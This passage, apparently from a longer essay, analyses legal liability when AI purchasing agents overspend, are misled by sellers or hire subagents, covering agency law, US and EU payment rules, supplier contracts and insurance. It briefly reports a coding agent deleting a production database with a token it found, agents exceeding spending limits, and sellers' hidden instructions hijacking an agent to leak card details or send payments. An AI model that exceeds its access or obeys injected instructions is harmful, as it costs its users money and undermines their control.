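Dana might be able to disown the purchase if a human agent had exceeded her instructions. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's act binds the principal if the agent had actual authority, meaning that the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted the act. The act also binds the principal if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that the seller reasonably believed, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent could act for the principal. For example, a firm that appoints a head of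 purchasing is bound by that person's ordinary orders, even those above a secret $1,000 limit.

A data firm that sees only a wallet address doesn't know there is a principal, so it can't have formed any belief about Dana. Under the Restatement's rule on undisclosed principals, she couldn't rely on a private instruction that gave her agent less authority than a seller who knew about her would reasonably have expected. She would also ratify an unauthorised purchase, and be bound by it, if she learned the facts and kept the benefit.

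Under the Restatement, an agent is responsible for its subagents, but it may appoint one only if the principal has expressly or implicitly authorized it to do so.

A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the seller, the principal or both. Software can't compensate anyone, and the commentary to the Restatement of Agency doesn't treat it as an agent. It calls programs instrumentalities of the people who use them, and those people face the same legal consequences when a program malfunctions as when any other tool does.

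Dana could object that an ordinary tool doesn't choose among sellers or hire other tools. The seller could reply that she chose the software and could have limited its wallet. The seller has the better case for now, because the Restatement, UETA and the Model Law all start from the user's responsibility for the program. Treating the software as an agent instead of a tool would also make only a limited difference, since a secret limit rarely helps the principal of a human agent either.

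The company behind the software may still be the agent in law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of HR software. The court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers that used it, which exposed Workday to liability. If courts applied this reasoning to shopping, the supplier of Dana's agents might owe her a human agent's duties of obedience and care. However, the decision concerned hiring and did not settle whether Workday was liable.

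### Payments that the bank treats as authorised

Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a consumer loses when a thief uses her debit card. She loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, her liability for later transfers has no limit.

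These limits don't protect Dana if she gave someone access and that person overspent. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* that the consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If a thief spent $300 with Dana's card and she reported it the same day, she would lose no more than $50, but if her agent spent the $300 against her instructions, she could lose it all.

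Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers software. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers the position between customers and banks largely settled: a customer who gives her credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for how they are used, unless she has told the bank that the permission has ended or the bank has breached its own security procedures. Chargeflow calls the question open because the comment refers to a person, such as a relative or co-worker. The regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a human being or an organisation.

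Dana gains little from arguing that her agent isn't a person. A transfer is unauthorised only if it comes from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent isn't a person, the natural conclusion is that Dana made the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, Dana gave that company access. She would lose on either reading unless somebody else had taken control of the agent.

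Consumers could also argue that an agent's mistaken payment is an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E requires banks to correct. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned that banks might unwittingly bear the cost of agents' mistakes. But a bank that sent the exact amount to the exact recipient in the agent's order would have a strong defence.

Credit cards protect consumers better. Regulation Z caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, although a purchase can count as authorised if the agent had apparent authority. Consumers can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that, in practice, the merchant bears the loss in such a dispute.

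Visa has sided with sellers on whether an agent was authorized to buy. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", the platform that places the orders. The rules don't create a new dispute procedure, and they can't remove consumers' statutory rights. A cardholder could still complain that goods never arrived, but would find it harder to argue that her agent acted without her authorization.

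### Consent in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment provider must normally refund a payment by the end of the next business day if the payer did not consent to it in the form they had agreed. A record that somebody used the payer's login does not necessarily prove that she consented. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her credentials.

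The result therefore depends on where Dana sets her limit. If her bank issues a virtual card with a €50 ceiling and then processes an €80 purchase, she never consented to that payment and can demand a refund. If she only typed "spend no more than €50" into the agent, the bank received a payment order in the agreed form and couldn't have known about the limit. Dana could argue that the agent had no power to consent to an €80 payment for her. The bank's position seems stronger, because banks couldn't process payments if instructions they had never seen could invalidate them.

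Consumers have some extra protection under "up-to" pricing. If a seller initiates a payment and the consumer's authorisation didn't fix the exact amount, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge is more than she could reasonably have expected.

Lawmakers are reviewing these rules. The UK Treasury asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agent payments, in a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026. On 11 November, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every contract, only some or none. Using an agent would not waive their rights. The proposal isn't law, and it would leave the validity of contracts to national law.

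### Most buyers of computing are businesses

Businesses make most purchases of data, API calls and computing time, so these consumer protections don't apply to them. Regulation E covers only accounts "established primarily for personal, family, or household purposes", as quoted by BankersOnline, a site for bank staff. If Dana buys the records for her employer and pays from its bank account, the regulation doesn't apply.

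American states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to business transfers and wires. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a login and a signed request. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An agent that holds the company's credentials will pass the procedure, so the company usually bears the loss. In Europe, a business can agree with its payment provider to give up many of PSD2's protections.

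In the United States, the $50 cap on liability for unauthorised use applies to business credit cards as well as consumer ones, although an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up. The statutory right to dispute a billing error doesn't cover business credit, so the company depends on the card network's chargeback rules.

Stablecoin payments offer the least protection. Settlement can't be reversed, and a wallet whose keys Dana holds has no bank behind it that could owe her a refund. The American consumer regulator proposed in January 2025 to extend Regulation E to some digital-currency accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by a trade group for retail banks, warns that agents looking for lower fees may move consumers to payment systems with fewer protections. Banks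 have a commercial interest in that warning, but the difference is real:

| How the agent pays | If Dana buys for herself | If Dana's employer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | Capped losses from theft, but full liability for an agent that overspends until she notifies the bank | The bank's contract and, for transfers, the agreed security procedure |
| Credit card | A $50 cap on unauthorised use and a right to dispute goods not delivered as agreed | Usually the same cap, but disputes depend on network and issuer rules |
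| Stablecoin from the buyer's own wallet | A claim against the seller | A claim against the seller |

The contract between the customer and the supplier governs cloud and API bills. A supplier may forgive part of a runaway bill, as AWS did for the agent on DN42, but dev112 asked two suppliers and both refused.

### Claims against the agent's supplier

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused the loss. The defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the loss or that others were at fault.

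The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so if a defective agent wastes Dana's $20 or exposes her to a $5,000 demand, she can't claim either sum under the directive. American courts also generally refuse to award purely financial losses under product liability law and leave them to contract law.

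The contract usually favours the supplier. Software companies often exclude indirect losses and cap the rest at the fees the customer has paid. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025, for example, capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. If Dana paid $20 a month for her agents under such a clause, she could recover at most $240 of the $5,000.

Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such clauses don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may examine them closely when the company disclaiming responsibility controlled the agent in practice. Courts do enforce some limits against consumers who accepted the terms, so the statement about consumers is too broad if it includes them. But the supplier's terms can't limit a claim by someone who never accepted them, such as the directory's owner.

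Regulators can act where a private claim would be too small to pursue. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson also said new laws weren't needed yet.

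Ferguson's remarks did not create a rule, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no statute or court decision supports them. Zweifel-Keegan therefore goes too far in concluding that companies now face a de facto federal standard for detailed logs. Ferguson has also taken a narrow view of developers' liability. In 2024 he opposed a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because he thought a supplier shouldn't be liable merely because customers could misuse its product.

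His description of a tool that does what someone tells it to do doesn't fit every failure. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, that deleted a production database in about nine seconds despite explicit safety rules. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Dana's main agent also departed from its instructions when it dropped the licence condition. In such cases an audit trail may show that nobody ordered the harmful act, and the question becomes who gave the software so much access or sold it with inadequate safeguards.

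On 30 September, BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the FTC had begun an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers that AI labs' technology poses to consumers. An investigation can change how companies behave, but it doesn't by itself repay Dana.

### A foolish purchase within the mandate

Suppose the data agent pays $0.02 a record when another seller offers the same records for $0.01. The purchase fits the task and the budget, and the data firm did nothing wrong. Dana has to pay the $20, and neither her bank nor her card issuer owes her anything.

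She might still claim the extra $10 from the agent's supplier. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket meets every condition she stated, but she can argue that she had obviously asked for a journey she could complete. The supplier can answer that no user lists every preference, and that if every unstated preference counted, it would have to compensate anyone who regretted a purchase.

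The claim over the flight is stronger than Dana's claim over the records, because nobody can use the ticket, while the records are merely expensive. Dana should bear the $10 unless the supplier promised to find the lowest price or the agent ignored a cheaper offer it had already found.

### A purchase over the limit

Now suppose Dana tells her agents to spend no more than $50 in total, but the wallet holds $500. The data agent orders 4,000 records for $80, and the data firm spends $48 on model calls and delivers the records.

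If the firm saw only a valid payment, then between the two of them Dana should bear the loss. She gave the agent access to the money, and the firm could not have found out her limit. If she could cancel the purchase, an innocent seller would lose $48.

The result should change if the agent had presented a mandate with a $50 ceiling. The firm would then have known, or could easily have checked, that the agent had no authority to spend $80. Under agency law, it would be unreasonable for the firm to believe otherwise, and article 8 of the Model Law might also prevent it from relying on the order. The signed mandate and receipts that AP2 produces would be the main evidence.

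Whether Dana or the agent's supplier bears the loss depends partly on how she set the limit. If she used a spending control that the supplier advertised, and it failed, the supplier broke its promise and should repay the $30 above her limit. If she only typed the limit into her request, the law is unsettled. Dana can argue that a product sold to spend money must at least obey a clear numerical limit, while the supplier can argue that she ignored the reliable control it offered. Her argument is stronger if the product accepted the typed limit without a warning, because an ordinary user would assume that the limit worked.

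### A deceptive seller

The data firm should return the $20 because it falsely described its records as "fully licensed". A buyer can usually cancel a contract she made because of a material false statement, or claim damages if the statement became a term of the contract.

The firm might argue that no human read the words and that no log proves they influenced the data agent. Dana can reply that a seller who writes a listing for software to read shouldn't escape liability because software read it. She can also present the licence as a promise in the contract, which makes it less important to prove what led the agent to buy. Her argument is better because sellers could otherwise lie freely to every buyer that uses an agent.

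Winning the argument may not get her money back. If she paid by personal credit card, she could dispute the purchase, and the merchant would bear the loss. If she paid over x402, she would need the firm to send a refund or a court to order one.

The directory's owner may not have a valid claim to the $5,000. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had planted fictitious listings in its directory to detect copying, and four of them appeared in a rival's directory. The US Supreme Court found no copyright infringement because the rival had copied only facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The result could be different if Dana had copied original text or broken a contract with the owner. The EU also has a separate right protecting databases against the extraction of a substantial part. If the claim is valid, Dana may have to pay first and then try to recover the money from the data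 firm.

A seller could also use hidden instructions to get Dana's card number from her agent and then charge the card. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if a person obtained the means of access through fraud, so the limits on her liability should apply. The outcome is less clear if the hidden instructions make the agent send the payment. Dana can argue that the seller initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent. The bank can argue that her own agent initiated it, just as a person who is deceived into sending a payment initiates that payment. Her case is strongest if the instructions overrode the agent's task altogether, and weakest if they were only a false advertisement.

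### Another firm's agent at the third hop

Suppose a separate company runs the cleaning agent that corrects addresses in Dana's records. The data agent gives it $4 to spend, but the cleaning agent orders $40 worth of address checks.

If the company charges Dana a fixed $4 for clean records, it is a supplier. It pays for the address checks itself, and Dana owes nothing beyond the $4. The Montana court drew this distinction in the barley case.

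The case is harder if the cleaning agent spends Dana's money under authority that her data agent passed on. The address service could argue that Dana should answer for the whole chain because she released a system that could hire helpers and benefited from the work. Dana could reply that she never authorised anyone to appoint the cleaning agent, had no control over it and didn't know it existed. Under UNCITRAL's factors, the cleaning company has the strongest link to the order because it deployed and controlled the agent that placed it. But the Model Law leaves agency law in place, so a court could still find that the company had ordered on Dana's behalf.

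The fairest result is for Dana to owe at most $4, and only if her agents had permission to hire others. The cleaning company should bear the other $36, because its system exceeded a limit it had accepted. If the address service could see the $4 limit and ignored it, the service should bear the $36 instead. Dana should be liable for more only if she led the service to believe the cleaning agent had wider authority, for example by registering it on her own account.

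No precedent settles who bears the loss. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects chains of agents from several vendors to make it much harder to assign responsibility, but says such cases have not fully arrived. Many may never reach a court, because a loss as small as $36 doesn't justify a lawyer's fee.

### Escrow, insurance and underwriting

When a lawsuit would cost more than the loss, the parties can decide in advance who pays. With escrow, for example, Dana would get her $20 back without suing if the records failed an agreed test.

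The test has to be cheap. A program can count records and check for empty fields at almost no cost, but half an hour of a person's time on a licence dispute, at $40 an hour, costs $20, as much as the whole order. The data firm must also spend $12 on model calls before it gets paid. Escrow therefore suits larger orders or standard goods that software can inspect.

The data firm could promise to cover claims by outsiders, which lawyers call an indemnity. The firm would then be legally responsible for the $5,000, but a firm that sells stolen data may have no money when the claim arrives. Insurance moves the loss to a company that keeps reserves for such claims.

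An insurer sets a price by estimating how likely each kind of loss is and how large it would be. If 1% of $20 orders fail completely, the average loss is 20 cents an order, and the insurer might charge 30 cents to cover its costs and leave a margin. On 10,000 independent orders, it would collect $3,000 and expect to pay out about $2,000. The number of failed orders would rarely differ from 100 by more than 20 or 30, so the premiums would almost always cover the losses.

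That calculation fails if all 10,000 buyers use the same agent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update makes every copy buy worthless records on the same day. The average loss is still 20 cents an order, but if that happens, the insurer owes $200,000 and has collected $3,000. The insurer would need large reserves, a limit on its total exposure to any one model, or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

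Insurers disagree on whether to cover this risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a business can't assume that its general liability policy covers an agent's mistakes. But in 2025, Armilla began arranging cover for AI failures with insurers at Lloyd's of London.

An insurer could also underwrite each purchase separately, deciding beforehand whether to cover it and at what price. It could charge little when the seller is known, the mandate is signed and spending has a hard cap, and refuse cover when the seller is unknown or the agent has access to an unlimited card. It could also make Dana bear the first $10 of any loss, to give her a reason to set sensible limits. A company that accepted liability at one of Tomašev and colleagues' firebreaks could buy the same kind of cover to back its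 promise.

Card networks already do something similar by promising cardholders more than the law requires, which merchants pay for through the fee on each card payment. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that developers, merchants and banks write private network rules of this kind for agent payments. Stablecoin systems could adopt them too, but somebody would have to fund the refunds. A 1% fee would add 20 cents to Dana's $20 order, which equals the average loss in the example above and leaves nothing for administration. If the data agent bought one record at a time, the same fee would be $0.0002 a payment, so the network could afford to cover such purchases only by handling claims automatically and in bulk.
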